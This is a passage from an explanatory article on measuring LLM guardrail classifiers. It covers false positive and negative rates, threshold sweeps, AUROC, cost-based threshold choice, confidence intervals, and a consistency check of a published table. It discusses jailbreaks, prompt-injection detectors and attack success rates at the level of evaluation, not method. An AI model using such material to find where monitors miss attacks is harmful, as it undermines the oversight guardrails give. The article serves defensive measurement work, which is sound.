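# Reading ablation studies and threshold sweeps of guardrail classifiers: false positives, false negatives and latency

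## How a guardrail classifier turns a score into a decision

A guardrail classifier is a model, or sometimes a set of rules, that scores the text going into or coming out of an AI system for harm. If the score is high enough, the surrounding software blocks the text, shows a warning or runs a further check. Developers put guardrails around large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not work every time, and people write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round that training. A guardrail is usually separate software, so developers can add or retune it without retraining the LLM.

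Guardrails sometimes block harmless requests or let harmful ones through, and they take time to run. Papers that propose a new guardrail report these errors and delays, usually alongside experiments in which the researchers removed or adjusted parts of the system.

### Where a guardrail sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts guardrails by whether they act before the prompt reaches the LLM, while the LLM is computing, or after it has produced an answer. Checking the prompt saves compute because the LLM never runs on a blocked prompt, but the classifier has to judge the request without the LLM's response. A check on the answer can use the actual output, but an answer can be hard to judge without the question.

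Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) encountered that last problem at Anthropic, as they describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another that read answers in isolation, and testers found ways past the pair. They replaced both with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the conversation as the answer appears, a batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time.

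AI agents call tools and take actions as well as writing text, so their guardrails also need to check proposed actions. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls for agents, describes several such systems. ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and tests sequences of agent actions against them. LlamaFirewall detects jailbreaks, checks whether the agent is still pursuing its stated goal, and scans the code it writes.

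The same classifier can have different error rates at different points in a system. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, at two stages of an agent that carries out physical tasks. It raised false alarms on 2.68% of safe tasks at the perception stage and 18.39% at the planning stage. Readers therefore need to know where researchers placed Llama Guard to interpret a published error rate for it.

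Many systems have checks at more than one point. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports how many jailbreaks get past its input check and what fraction of those its output check catches. Counting only the first check's errors overstates how many jailbreaks the whole system misses and understates its false alarms, because each later check can catch a jailbreak but can also block a harmless request.

### One request, from text to block

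Suppose someone types a question into a chatbot that has a guardrail on the prompt. The classifier is often a small language model with a different ending. In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), for instance, a "classification head" reduces the model's internal representation of the text to a single number z, and a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the score. The software then compares it with a fixed threshold t:

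flag the item if score ≥ t, otherwise let it pass.

If the guardrail flags the question, the user gets a stock refusal. Otherwise, the question goes to the LLM unchanged.

A suitable threshold for a score between 0 and 1 can be far below 0.5, because the score is not necessarily a probability of harm. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, which means instructions placed in a model's input to divert it from its task. He set each detector's threshold at the 0.99 quantile of its scores for benign prompts, so that it would flag about 1% of them. The threshold was 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2 and 0.004 for the larger of two Prompt-Guard-2 models. Either detector would therefore block a prompt it scored at 0.03, although that score looks like only a 3% chance of an attack. Thresholds from different classifiers are on different scales, so readers can compare only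 the error rates they produce.

Biswas's rule starts from a limit on false alarms. *Beyond Red-Teaming* instead uses the Youden index, choosing the threshold that maximises the share of harmful items flagged plus the share of benign items passed. This rule weights the false positive and false negative rates equally, regardless of how serious each kind of error is or how rare harmful items are.

Some guardrails have more than two possible actions, and some combine several judgments into one score. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) guards an agent that does scientific research. Before each tool call, an LLM adds 0.4 to the score if the underlying request is harmful, another 0.4 if the call forms a dangerous sequence with earlier calls, and 0, 0.1 or 0.2 depending on how unsafe the call is by itself. The system blocks the call if the score is above 0.5, steers the agent towards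 a safer alternative if it is from 0.4 to 0.5, and allows the call if it is below 0.4. In one biology case, the request and each call seemed harmless, but the sequence seemed dangerous. The score was 0.4, so the system modified the call.

### The four outcomes

To measure any of this, researchers need a set of items that somebody has already labelled harmful or benign. Each decision then has one of four outcomes. A harmful item that the guardrail flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it passes is a false negative (FN). A benign item that it flags is a false positive (FP), and one that it passes is a true negative (TN). The usual rates follow from the counts:

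- False-positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign items that the guardrail flags.
- False-negative rate: FNR = FN / (FN + TP), the share of harmful items that it misses. Recall is 1 − FNR.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are harmful.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

The denominator of FPR includes only benign items, and that of FNR only harmful ones. The denominators of precision and F1 include both, so these metrics depend on how many of each there are.

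In an invented example, a guardrail's scores on benign requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and its scores on harmful requests follow a normal distribution with mean 3, both with standard deviation 1. These scores can take any value, like z before the sigmoid. The sigmoid preserves their order, so the example works the same with or without it. The two groups are well separated, with a random harmful request outscoring a random benign one about 98% of the time. Papers report this figure as AUROC.

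With the threshold at 2.326, the FPR is 1%, because 1% of a standard normal distribution lies above that point. The threshold is 0.674 standard deviations below the harmful mean, and a quarter of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the FNR is 25%. This example is generous compared with the three detectors that Biswas tested, which missed between 53% and 84% of the injections in his standard set at the same 1% FPR.

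### A million requests

Most chatbot users are not trying to do harm. Suppose that 1,000 requests in a million are harmful, a prevalence of 0.1%. The table compares the invented guardrail's results on that traffic with its results on a balanced test set, the kind researchers often build.

| | Traffic: 1,000 harmful, 999,000 benign | Test set: 1,000 harmful, 1,000 benign |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 750 | 750 |
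| False negatives | 250 | 250 |
| False positives | 9,990 | 10 |
| True negatives | 989,010 | 990 |
| FPR | 1% | 1% |
| FNR | 25% | 25% |
| Precision | 7.0% | 98.7% |
| F1 | 12.8% | 85.2% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 87.0% |

The guardrail, the threshold and both error rates are the same in the two columns. Yet on the test set nearly every flag is correct, and on the traffic a reviewer would read about thirteen harmless requests for every harmful one. Writing π for prevalence, the relation is

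precision = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR].

When π is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, and even a tiny FPR can produce far more false positives than true positives. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail adapted to Taiwan's linguistic context, treats FPR as its main practical concern because safe inputs greatly outnumber unsafe ones in moderation.

Precision depends heavily on how common harmful items are. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, tested a prompt guardrail on 369 harmful and 238 benign items. The guardrail missed six harmful items and falsely flagged one benign item. Its precision was therefore 363 out of 364, or 99.7%, in large part because about three in five test items were harmful. With the same error rates at a prevalence of 0.1%, a million requests would produce about 4,200 false flags and 984 catches, and precision would drop to 19%. This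 is a rough projection, since a single false flag is weak evidence for any rate. Chen also chose benign items meant to be difficult, such as legal questions full of alarming words, so ordinary traffic might well produce fewer false flags.

Accuracy misleads in the opposite direction. On the million requests, a guardrail that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate, which is higher than the invented guardrail's accuracy. F1 is better in this respect because it leaves out true negatives, but the name covers more than one calculation. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, by Kumar, Birur and colleagues at the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI (2025), reports a *weighted* F1, which averages the F1 of each class in proportion to class size. On the traffic in the table, the weighted F1 would be 99.4%, against 12.8% for the harmful class alone.

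FPR and FNR avoid these problems, and small differences in FPR matter. On one benign test set, *GuardrailAgent* reports an FPR of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. If real traffic resembled that set, the 999,000 benign requests would yield roughly 1,000, 6,000 and 22,000 false flags. But a low FPR alone doesn't show that a guardrail works well, because a guardrail that flags very little will also have one. In the same paper, Llama Guard 4 detected 54% of jailbreaks collected in the wild, while the paper's own system, with an FPR of 1.6%, detected 87.5%.

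Companies that run guardrails on live traffic usually lack labels for it, so they report the share of all requests flagged. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for their final system. This share includes correct flags as well as false ones, so it is neither the FPR nor the FNR. When harmful requests are rare, it is close to the FPR. For example, the invented guardrail flags 1.07% of the million requests and has an FPR of 1%.

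### What an error rate belongs to

A guardrail's operating point is its pair of error rates at one threshold. (*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the true-positive rate, or recall, in place of FNR, which gives the same information.) The operating point stays the same when only prevalence changes, as Biswas notes, but it shifts when the *kind* of harmful or benign item changes. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B on two populations. On a curated set of violations, it caught 85% and wrongly blocked 9% of benign items. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which injected instructions try to hijack an agent, it caught 54% and wrongly blocked 10%. The classifier had learned categories of harmful content, and an instruction that hijacks an agent may not contain any such content.

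A per-step FPR from one paper is also not comparable with a per-trajectory FPR from another. *DreamGuard* (2026) evaluates whole agent trajectories and counts a safe trajectory as a false positive if the guardrail intervenes at any step. If a guardrail wrongly flagged 1% of safe steps, each task took 20 steps and errors were independent, 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of safe trajectories would contain a false flag. Errors within a trajectory probably cluster, which would lower that figure.

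### Attack success rate is a different quantity

Work on jailbreaks often reports an attack success rate (ASR), which readers easily mistake for an FNR. An FNR is the share of harmful items that get past the guardrail. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail lets it through and the LLM then produces a harmful answer. They use a separate term, "pass guardrail rate", for how often attacks get past the guardrail.

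The false negative rate (FNR) and the attack success rate (ASR) can differ widely. Biswas found that ProtectAI-v2 missed 143 of 210 documents with injected instructions, an FNR of 68%. He also gave all 210 to a real model with 7 billion parameters, and only 26% of the injections both got past the detector and worked. On a smaller model the figure was 29%, although the detector, its threshold and its FNR had not changed. Using an LLM that is more or less likely to follow injected instructions can therefore change the ASR even when the guardrail stays the same.

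Usage also varies. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports its classifier's FPR and FNR alongside an attack success rate (ASR) that counts adversarial outputs accepted by every guardrail in the system. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of ASRs are invalid because the figures measure different things. An ASR depends on which prompts the testers chose, who or what judged the answers, and whether an attacker got one try or several. The number of tries has a large effect. With ten independent attempts against the invented guardrail, an attacker would get past it at least once 94% of the time, with the FNR still at 25%.

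### Three tests

Researchers use three tests to defend the design of a guardrail, and the *SciTrace* paper contains all of them.

In a *component ablation*, researchers remove or replace one part of the system and measure the rest again. This can show whether that part contributes anything while the other parts stay in place.

A *weight-sensitivity test* varies the weights used to combine several signals, such as the two weights of 0.4 in SciTrace's score, and measures how much the results change. It can show whether the reported performance depends on one particular choice of weights.

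A *threshold sweep* keeps every score fixed and computes the error rates at many thresholds. It shows which operating points are possible for a classifier on a given population, and therefore how many more false flags would come with a lower false negative rate.

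## How to read a threshold sweep

To run a threshold sweep, researchers score every test item once, save the scores, and then work out which items the guardrail would flag at each threshold.

This limits how the error rates can move. Raising the threshold can take benign items out of the flagged group but cannot put any in, so FPR can never rise. A harmful item that scores below the threshold also scores below any higher one, so FNR can never fall. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, writes the two rates as

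FPR(t) = 1 − F_benign(t) and FNR(t) = F_harmful(t),

where F(t) is the share of a group that scores below t. The rule holds for any classifier, however bad, and any test set, however small or unrepresentative. It requires only that the items and their scores stay the same. If the score comes from an LLM whose answers vary from run to run, and the researchers rescore the items at every threshold, either rate can move the wrong way by chance.

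Accuracy, precision and F1 can each go up and then down as the threshold rises, so a reader can't spot a mistake from their direction alone.

A sweep can also contain fewer operating points than thresholds, because the results change only when the threshold passes a score that some item has. The SciTrace score from the previous section can take only nine values, so a sweep of a hundred thresholds would produce at most ten operating points. Moving its threshold from 0.25 to 0.35 would change nothing, and that would be little evidence that the system is robust.

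The invented guardrail from the previous section gives the sweep below, again for a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Threshold | FPR | FNR | False flags | Harmful requests caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 9% | 49,950 | 912 | 1.8% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 25% | 9,990 | 750 | 7.0% |
| 3.090 | 0.1% | 54% | 999 | 464 | 32% |

Moving from the first row to the second removes about 40,000 false flags but lets 162 more harmful requests through, or roughly 250 false flags avoided for each extra miss. Moving from the second row to the third removes about 9,000 more false flags but lets another 286 harmful requests through, or about 31 avoided for each extra miss. The guardrail is equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in all three rows, so the best row depends on how much worse a miss is than a false flag.

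### ROC, precision-recall and log-scaled curves

Papers usually draw a sweep as a curve, most often the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against FPR with one point for each threshold. A perfect classifier's curve passes through the top left corner, where recall is 100% and FPR is 0%. A classifier that guesses at random produces a diagonal line. A change in prevalence doesn't change the curve as long as the score distributions within each group stay the same.

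On linear axes, though, the part of an ROC curve that matters for a guardrail takes up little of the plot. All three rows of the table above lie in the leftmost twentieth, and the stretch from 0.1% to 1% FPR covers less than a hundredth of the width. The invented guardrail's recall rises from 46% to 75% over that stretch, but the rise looks like part of a vertical line. The curves of two guardrails with very different miss rates at 0.1% FPR can therefore appear to overlap.

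On a logarithmic FPR axis running from 0.01% to 100%, each factor of ten gets a quarter of the width, so the gap between 0.1% and 1% is easy to see. Some researchers plot FNR instead of recall, also on a logarithmic axis, so that a fall from 2% to 1% takes up as much room as a fall from 20% to 10%. The left end of a log-scaled curve looks as reliable as the rest, but it is often based on only a handful of false positives.

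A precision-recall curve changes with prevalence because precision does. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, isolated this effect with synthetic scores. They started with 100 positive and 100 negative items, then repeated every negative item 99 times, which cut prevalence from 50% to 1% without changing the score distribution of either group. The ROC curves for the two sets were identical, with an AUROC of 0.866, but average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, dropped from 0.884 to 0.354.

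Both figures are correct. An average precision of 0.354 is far better than the roughly 0.01 that random scores would get at that prevalence, while the 0.884 should be compared with a random score of about 0.5. Readers should therefore check the test set's prevalence before reading a precision-recall curve, and should not compare average precision between test sets with different prevalence. They should also check how the researchers computed the area when scores take few values, as SciTrace's do. After Baygin and colleagues rounded their low-prevalence scores to seven distinct values, average precision was 0.230, but joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gave 0.412.

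### What AUROC averages over

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one. It also equals the average recall over all FPRs from 0% to 100%, with every FPR weighted equally.

That average is a problem because half of it comes from thresholds nobody would use in a deployed chatbot, where the guardrail would flag more than half of all harmless requests. FPRs of 1% or less, where a guardrail for ordinary traffic has to operate, make up only one hundredth of the average.

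A second invented guardrail shows how much AUROC can hide. Call the original guardrail A. Guardrail B has the same benign scores, but its harmful scores have mean 2.372 rather than 3 and standard deviation 0.5 rather than 1. When both groups of scores are normal, Sameni gives

AUROC = Φ[(μ_harmful − μ_benign) / √(σ²_harmful + σ²_benign)],

where μ is a mean, σ a standard deviation and Φ the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. This comes to 0.983 for both guardrails.

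| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| FNR at 5% FPR | 9% | 7% |
| FNR at 1% FPR | 25% | 46% |
| FNR at 0.1% FPR | 54% | 92% |

B is slightly better at an FPR of 5% and nearly useless at 0.1%. Its scores for harmful requests cluster just above its scores for most benign ones, so a threshold high enough to let almost all benign requests through also lets most harmful ones through. The two guardrails have the same AUROC, so a reader couldn't see this difference in a paper that reported only AUROC.

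A single operating point only loosely constrains AUROC. Sameni shows that AUROC must lie between recall × (1 − FPR) and recall + (1 − FPR) − recall × (1 − FPR). With an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 25%, AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.743 to 0.998.

Baygin and colleagues mention a more technical objection by the statistician David Hand. AUROC in effect weighs false positives against false negatives differently for each classifier, although the harm done by a miss doesn't depend on which classifier missed it.

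AUROC is still useful for checking whether the scores rank items sensibly before anyone has chosen a threshold, and a very low value indicates poor performance at almost any operating point. But recall at a stated low FPR is much more informative for choosing between two guardrails.

### Rules for choosing the threshold

The most explicit way to choose a threshold is to put a cost on each error. If π is prevalence, c_FN the cost of a miss and c_FP the cost of a false flag, then

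expected cost per request = π · c_FN · FNR(t) + (1 − π) · c_FP · FPR(t).

The best threshold is the one that makes this smallest. At that threshold, a small increase would save exactly as much in false flags as it would add in misses. In terms of the two score densities f, this means

f_harmful(t) / f_benign(t) = (1 − π)c_FP / (π · c_FN).

For guardrail A, the ratio on the left is e^(3t − 4.5), so you can solve for the best threshold given the costs, or find the costs that would justify a given threshold. The table shows the second calculation at a prevalence of 0.1%.

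| Threshold | FPR | FNR | Cost of a miss, in false flags, that makes this threshold best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.500 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 999 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 9% | 647 |
| 2.326 | 1% | 25% | 84 |
| 3.090 | 0.1% | 54% | 8.5 |
| 3.802 | 0.007% | 79% | 1 |

A developer who picks an FPR of 1% for guardrail A is therefore acting as if one missed harmful request were as bad as 84 refusals of harmless ones. That ratio may be reasonable for insults but far too low for instructions that could help someone build a weapon. The formula assumes that all misses are equally bad, that somebody can estimate how bad they are, and that prevalence is known at least roughly. These assumptions are hard to meet, which is probably why many papers use simpler rules, though those rules still imply some trade-off between the two errors.

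**Youden's index**, which weights the two error rates equally, picks a threshold of 1.5 for guardrail A, the first row of the table. With this weighting, one miss counts as much as one false flag on a balanced test set, but as much as 999 false flags on traffic where 0.1% of requests are harmful. On that traffic, the 1.5 threshold would flag about 67,000 harmless requests per million. This may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a lightweight second check, but it is hard to defend if every flag means a refusal.

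**An FPR budget** sets the largest acceptable FPR and uses the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR within that limit. Biswas's 0.99 quantile rule, described in the previous section, is an example. The rule needs no harmful items, which is an advantage because they are hard to collect and attackers keep inventing new ones. However, it assumes that the benign sample resembles real traffic, and it does not limit the FNR.

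The budget can come from staffing. Sameni describes a hospital that can examine only so many referred patients, which limits true and false positives together:

π · recall(t) + (1 − π) · FPR(t) ≤ m,

where m is the largest share of cases that staff can handle. For a guardrail at low prevalence the first term is tiny. A team that can review 10,000 flags per million requests therefore has an FPR budget of just under 1%.

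Setting the threshold at **the lowest score among known harmful items** is a rule for people who want no misses. *Beyond Red-Teaming* compares this rule with Youden's index on three classifiers built from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 harmful and 100 benign items from ToxiGen, a data set of machine-generated hate speech and harmless text. The error rates below follow from the accuracy and recall the paper reports.

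| Classifier | AUROC | Youden threshold | FPR / FNR | Lowest-harmful-score threshold | FPR / FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.956 | 0.48 | 6% / 14% | 0.13 | 59% / 0% |
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 0.37 | 25% / 15% | 0.15 | 83% / 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.994 | 0.80 | 3% / 0% | 0.80 | 3% / 0% |

For BERT, catching the last 14 harmful items meant flagging 53 more benign ones. GPT-2 ended up flagging 83 of the 100 benign items. Llama-3.1-8B scored every harmful item at 0.80 or more, so both rules gave it the same threshold. (The researchers chose the thresholds on the same 200 items that they used to measure the error rates, which flatters both rules.)

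The zero in the last column applies only to those 100 harmful items. Among 10,000 harmful items from the same source, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B, all well below the thresholds that gave no misses on the 100 items.

This is expected, because the rule depends on a single extreme item. For guardrail A, the lowest score among 100 harmful items would be about 0.49 on average, and a threshold there would give an FPR of 31%. The lowest among 10,000 would be about −0.85, with an FPR of 80%. The second FPR is higher only because the researcher tested more harmful items, not because the guardrail is worse. A single benign item mislabeled as harmful could have the same effect.

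Some papers choose the threshold with the highest F1 or leave it at 0.5. Baygin and colleagues used synthetic scores to compare five rules for choosing a threshold, with a prevalence of 10% and a false negative weighted 20 times as heavily as a false positive. They chose each threshold on 2,000 items and measured its weighted error on another 2,000.

| Rule | Threshold | FPR | FNR | Cost per 1,000 items |
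|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 0.568 | 3.7% | 22% | 473.5 |
| Default | 0.500 | 6.0% | 18% | 414.0 |
| Youden's index | 0.415 | 9.8% | 11% | 308.0 |
| Lowest expected cost | 0.353 | 13.3% | 8% | 279.5 |
| Recall of at least 95% | 0.280 | 19.3% | 5% | 274.0 |

The F1 rule did worst because F1 doesn't account for a miss costing 20 times as much as a false flag. The lowest-cost rule came a close second to the recall rule, because the threshold with the lowest cost on one sample may not have the lowest cost on the next. The ranking depends on the relative costs of the two errors. If a miss and a false flag cost the same, the F1 threshold would have the lowest cost of the five on these figures, and the recall rule would have the highest.

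### Checking a published table: Guarded-V2X

The rates in a sweep constrain one another, so a reader can check a published table without the underlying data. A useful example is Guarded-V2X (August 2026), the transportation guardrail whose attack success rate came up in the previous section. It screens text that language models process in vehicle-to-everything (V2X) networks, such as roadside advisories and operators' instructions. One of its layers is a safety classifier with 110 million parameters, and the developers say they chose its threshold to minimise c_FP · FPR + c_FN · FNR while keeping FPR at or below 3%. The formula omits prevalence, so it treats harmful and benign messages as equally common unless the two costs already account for the difference.

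They recommend a threshold of 0.42. The first five columns below are their published results, and the last two follow from them.

| Threshold | Accuracy | FPR | FNR | Brier score | Total error | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.985 | 5.1% | 2.4% | 0.0041 | 1.5% | none possible |
| 0.42 | 0.977 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 0.0023 | 2.3% | 57% |
| 0.55 | 0.972 | 1.2% | 6.9% | 0.0068 | 2.8% | 28% |

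FPR changes as expected, but FNR falls from 2.4% to 2.0% as the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.42. This is impossible with fixed items and scores, because any harmful message that scored below 0.30 also scored below 0.42.

The accuracy in the first row is impossible too. Total error, which is 1 minus accuracy, is a weighted average of the two error rates:

total error = π · FNR + (1 − π) · FPR.

The overall error rate is a weighted average of the error rates on benign and harmful messages, so it must lie between them. At a threshold of 0.30, the classifier misclassified 5.1% of benign messages and 2.4% of harmful ones, so its overall error rate must be between 2.4% and 5.1%, whatever the mix. The accuracy of 0.985 implies an error rate of 1.5%, which is outside that range and therefore inconsistent with the other two figures.

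The other two rows pass that test, but they disagree about the test set. Rearranging the formula gives

π = (FPR − total error) / (FPR − FNR),

which is 57% for the second row and 28% for the third. A sweep uses the same items throughout, so prevalence should be the same in every row. Rounding can matter a lot in this calculation when FPR and FNR are close together. Baygin and colleagues give an example with an accuracy of 0.90, a recall of 0.91 and a specificity (1 − FPR) of 0.90, where rounding to two decimals makes every prevalence from 0% to 100% possible. Here, though, rounding cannot reconcile the rows. It allows from 43% to 71% in the second and from 26% to 30% in the third.

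According to the paper, the researchers calibrated on a development set of 1,000 benign and 1,000 adversarial messages. With that even split, the published error rates would give accuracies of 0.9625, 0.9765 and 0.9595, but only the second matches the table.

The fourth problem is the Brier score, which measures how good the scores are as probabilities:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

where p is the predicted probability of harm and y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one. Lower is better. The formula contains no threshold, so the Brier score should be the same in all three rows. It changes when the probabilities change, even if their order stays the same. Baygin and colleagues took one set of scores and made versions that were too cautious, well calibrated and overconfident. All three had an AUROC of 0.825 and an accuracy of 0.769 at a threshold of 0.5, while their Brier scores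 were 0.170, 0.157 and 0.168.

The published Brier scores are also oddly low. At a threshold of 0.42, each false positive has a score of at least 0.42 and adds at least 0.42², or 0.176, to the sum of squared errors. Each miss has a score below 0.42 and adds at least 0.58², or 0.336. The error rates on the development set correspond to 27 false positives and 20 misses. If the Brier score treats the classifier's scores as probabilities, these 47 mistakes alone would bring it to at least 0.0057, more than twice the 0.0023 in the table.

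A similar conflict appears elsewhere in the paper. On altered advisories from a public roadside data set, the researchers report an FPR of 3.1%, an FNR of 4.2% and an AUROC of 0.89. By Sameni's lower bound, those error rates require an AUROC of at least 0.958 × 0.969, or 0.928.

Fazekas and Kovács (2023) turned checks of this kind into a general method in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. Given the numbers of positive and negative items, their procedure looks for whole-number counts of true positives and true negatives that would reproduce every reported score after rounding. If there are none, the scores could not have come from the experiment as described. The software package *mlscorecheck* (2023) automates the search. In an earlier analysis of more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images, the two researchers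 concluded that most of the papers ranked algorithms by figures that were not directly comparable, even though all of them used the same test images.

Fazekas and Kovács state that when a check fails, either the scores or the reader's assumptions about the experiment may be wrong, and the check does not show which. Baygin and colleagues, for instance, raised a false alarm by treating averages over several test folds as results from a single test set.

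Much of the Guarded-V2X table could have an innocent explanation. The rows may come from different training runs, or from classifiers that the researchers recalibrated between rows, which could lower FNR and change the Brier score. If the runs also used different test items, the implied prevalences could differ. Differences between rows wouldn't explain the accuracy in the first row, because it conflicts with other figures in that row. But accuracy might describe the whole pipeline while FPR and FNR describe the classifier alone, or someone may have mistyped a figure. The same kind of mismatch could account for the low AUROC. The table's caption includes the word "Corrected", so the researchers have apparently revised it once already.

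Combining several runs is a less likely explanation. The paper describes its results as averages over three random seeds in one place and as medians in another. If every run used the same three thresholds, neither averages nor medians would make FNR fall. Medians also wouldn't explain the accuracy in the first row if half the test set is harmful. At least two of the three runs would need an FPR of 5.1% or more, and at least two would need a total error of 1.5% or less, so at least one run would need both. That is impossible, because an FPR of 5.1% on the harmless half alone makes the total error at least 2.55%.

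The recommended threshold may still be a sensible choice. Its accuracy is consistent with its error rates, and its FPR is within the 3% budget, while the FPR at 0.30 is not. But the table can't be used to estimate how many more misses the developers accepted in return for fewer false flags, because it shows both error rates as lower at 0.42 than at 0.30, and moving a threshold can't reduce both. The four outcome counts for each row, computed from one set of saved scores, would be enough to resolve this contradiction.

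## How much a test set can support

Outcome counts also show how precise a published rate is. Chen's FPR of 0.42% for COGNIT-Guard is given to two decimal places, but it comes from one false flag among 238 benign prompts. Each false flag adds 0.42 points, so the nearest other possible values were 0% and 0.84%.

### Intervals for a rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For a count of errors, the exact version is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper end is the true error rate at which a sample of this size would produce the observed number of errors or fewer 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the rate at which the sample would produce that number or more 2.5% of the time.

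If a classifier wrongly flags one of 238 benign test examples, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate is about 0.01% to 2.3%. In a million requests, 999,000 of them benign, that range is about 100 to 23,000 false flags.

| False flags observed | FPR | Exact 95% interval | Upper end ÷ observed FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 238 | 0.42% | 0.01% to 2.3% | 5.5 |
| 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% | 5.6 |
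| 10 of 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.18% | 1.8 |
| 100 of 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.08% to 0.12% | 1.2 |

The relative precision of a measured error rate depends almost entirely on the number of errors, not the number of items. One false flag in 1,000 benign prompts gives an estimate about as imprecise, relative to its size, as one false flag in 238.

The textbook formula, the Wald interval p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable here. For COGNIT-Guard it gives a range from −0.4% to 1.2%, which includes impossible negative rates and excludes plausible rates well above 1.2%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated the formula for classifiers with high recall or precision. With fewer than 50 items, its nominal 95% intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and in some cases 60% or less. Bowyer, Aitchison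 and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such error bars are usually far too narrow on small benchmarks, and advise against using them with fewer than a few hundred items.

The exact interval held up in Anglin's simulations, as did the Wilson interval, which is easy to compute by hand:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

In effect it adds about two errors and two correct decisions to the data before estimating the rate. Chen reports this interval, from 0.07% to 2.34%, next to the FPR in the full results table, so readers can see how little data the 0.42% is based on.

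The n in these formulas is the denominator of the rate, not the size of the test set. Anglin calculates that researchers need 145 harmful items to estimate a recall of about 90% to within 5 points either way, and 562 to estimate it to within 2.5 points. If 0.1% of requests were harmful, they would have to label about 145,000 randomly sampled requests to find 145 harmful ones. This is a large part of why researchers build balanced test sets.

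F1 has no single denominator, so researchers usually compute its confidence interval with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test items, with replacement, recompute F1, repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the middle 95% of the results. The method is unreliable when errors are rare. If a test contains one false flag, about 37% of the resamples will contain none. If it contains no errors, every resample will give a perfect score and the interval will have no width. To correct this, Anglin adds one artificial item to each of the four outcomes before resampling, which brought coverage for F1 close to 95% in almost all of her simulations.

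### Zero observed errors

When a test produces no errors, a simple rule gives a limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent items is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an upper 95% limit on the true rate. The *rule of three* is common in medicine, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients in which nobody had a given side effect. (It is a one-sided limit. The two-sided exact interval reaches about 3.7/n.)

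Chen's abstract reports an FPR of 0.00% for a live run of COGNIT-Guard as a cascade, in which a fast classifier handles most prompts and passes the uncertain ones to a larger model. The run included only 48 benign prompts, so the upper confidence limit on the FPR is about 6%. In an offline run of the cascade at the same threshold, the FPR was 2.52% (six of 238). If the true FPR were 2.52%, a test on 48 benign prompts would still produce no false flags 29% of the time. The two runs computed the fast classifier's scores differently, so their true FPRs may differ, but the live result is too imprecise to show whether they do.

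A developer needs about 3,000 benign prompts with no false flags to claim an FPR below 0.1%, or about 4,700 if there is one false flag.

The same medical guidance recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For a guardrail, zero misses means little if the testers tried only a few obvious attacks. The rule of three also assumes that later items come from the same source as the tested ones, which isn't true when someone uses an unfamiliar attack.

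### Comparing two guardrails on the same prompts

Researchers usually run the old and new versions of a guardrail on the same prompts. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the versions disagree, because prompts that both catch or both miss don't show which version is better. Let b be the number of harmful prompts that only the new version catches and c the number that only the old version catches. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, so b should follow a binomial distribution with b + c trials and a probability of one half.

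Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful prompts, the new version catches ten more than the old one, a gap of one percentage point. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Only new version catches | Only old version catches | Exact p-value | Approximate 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 | −0.1 to 2.1 points |
| 110 | 100 | 0.53 | −1.8 to 3.8 points |

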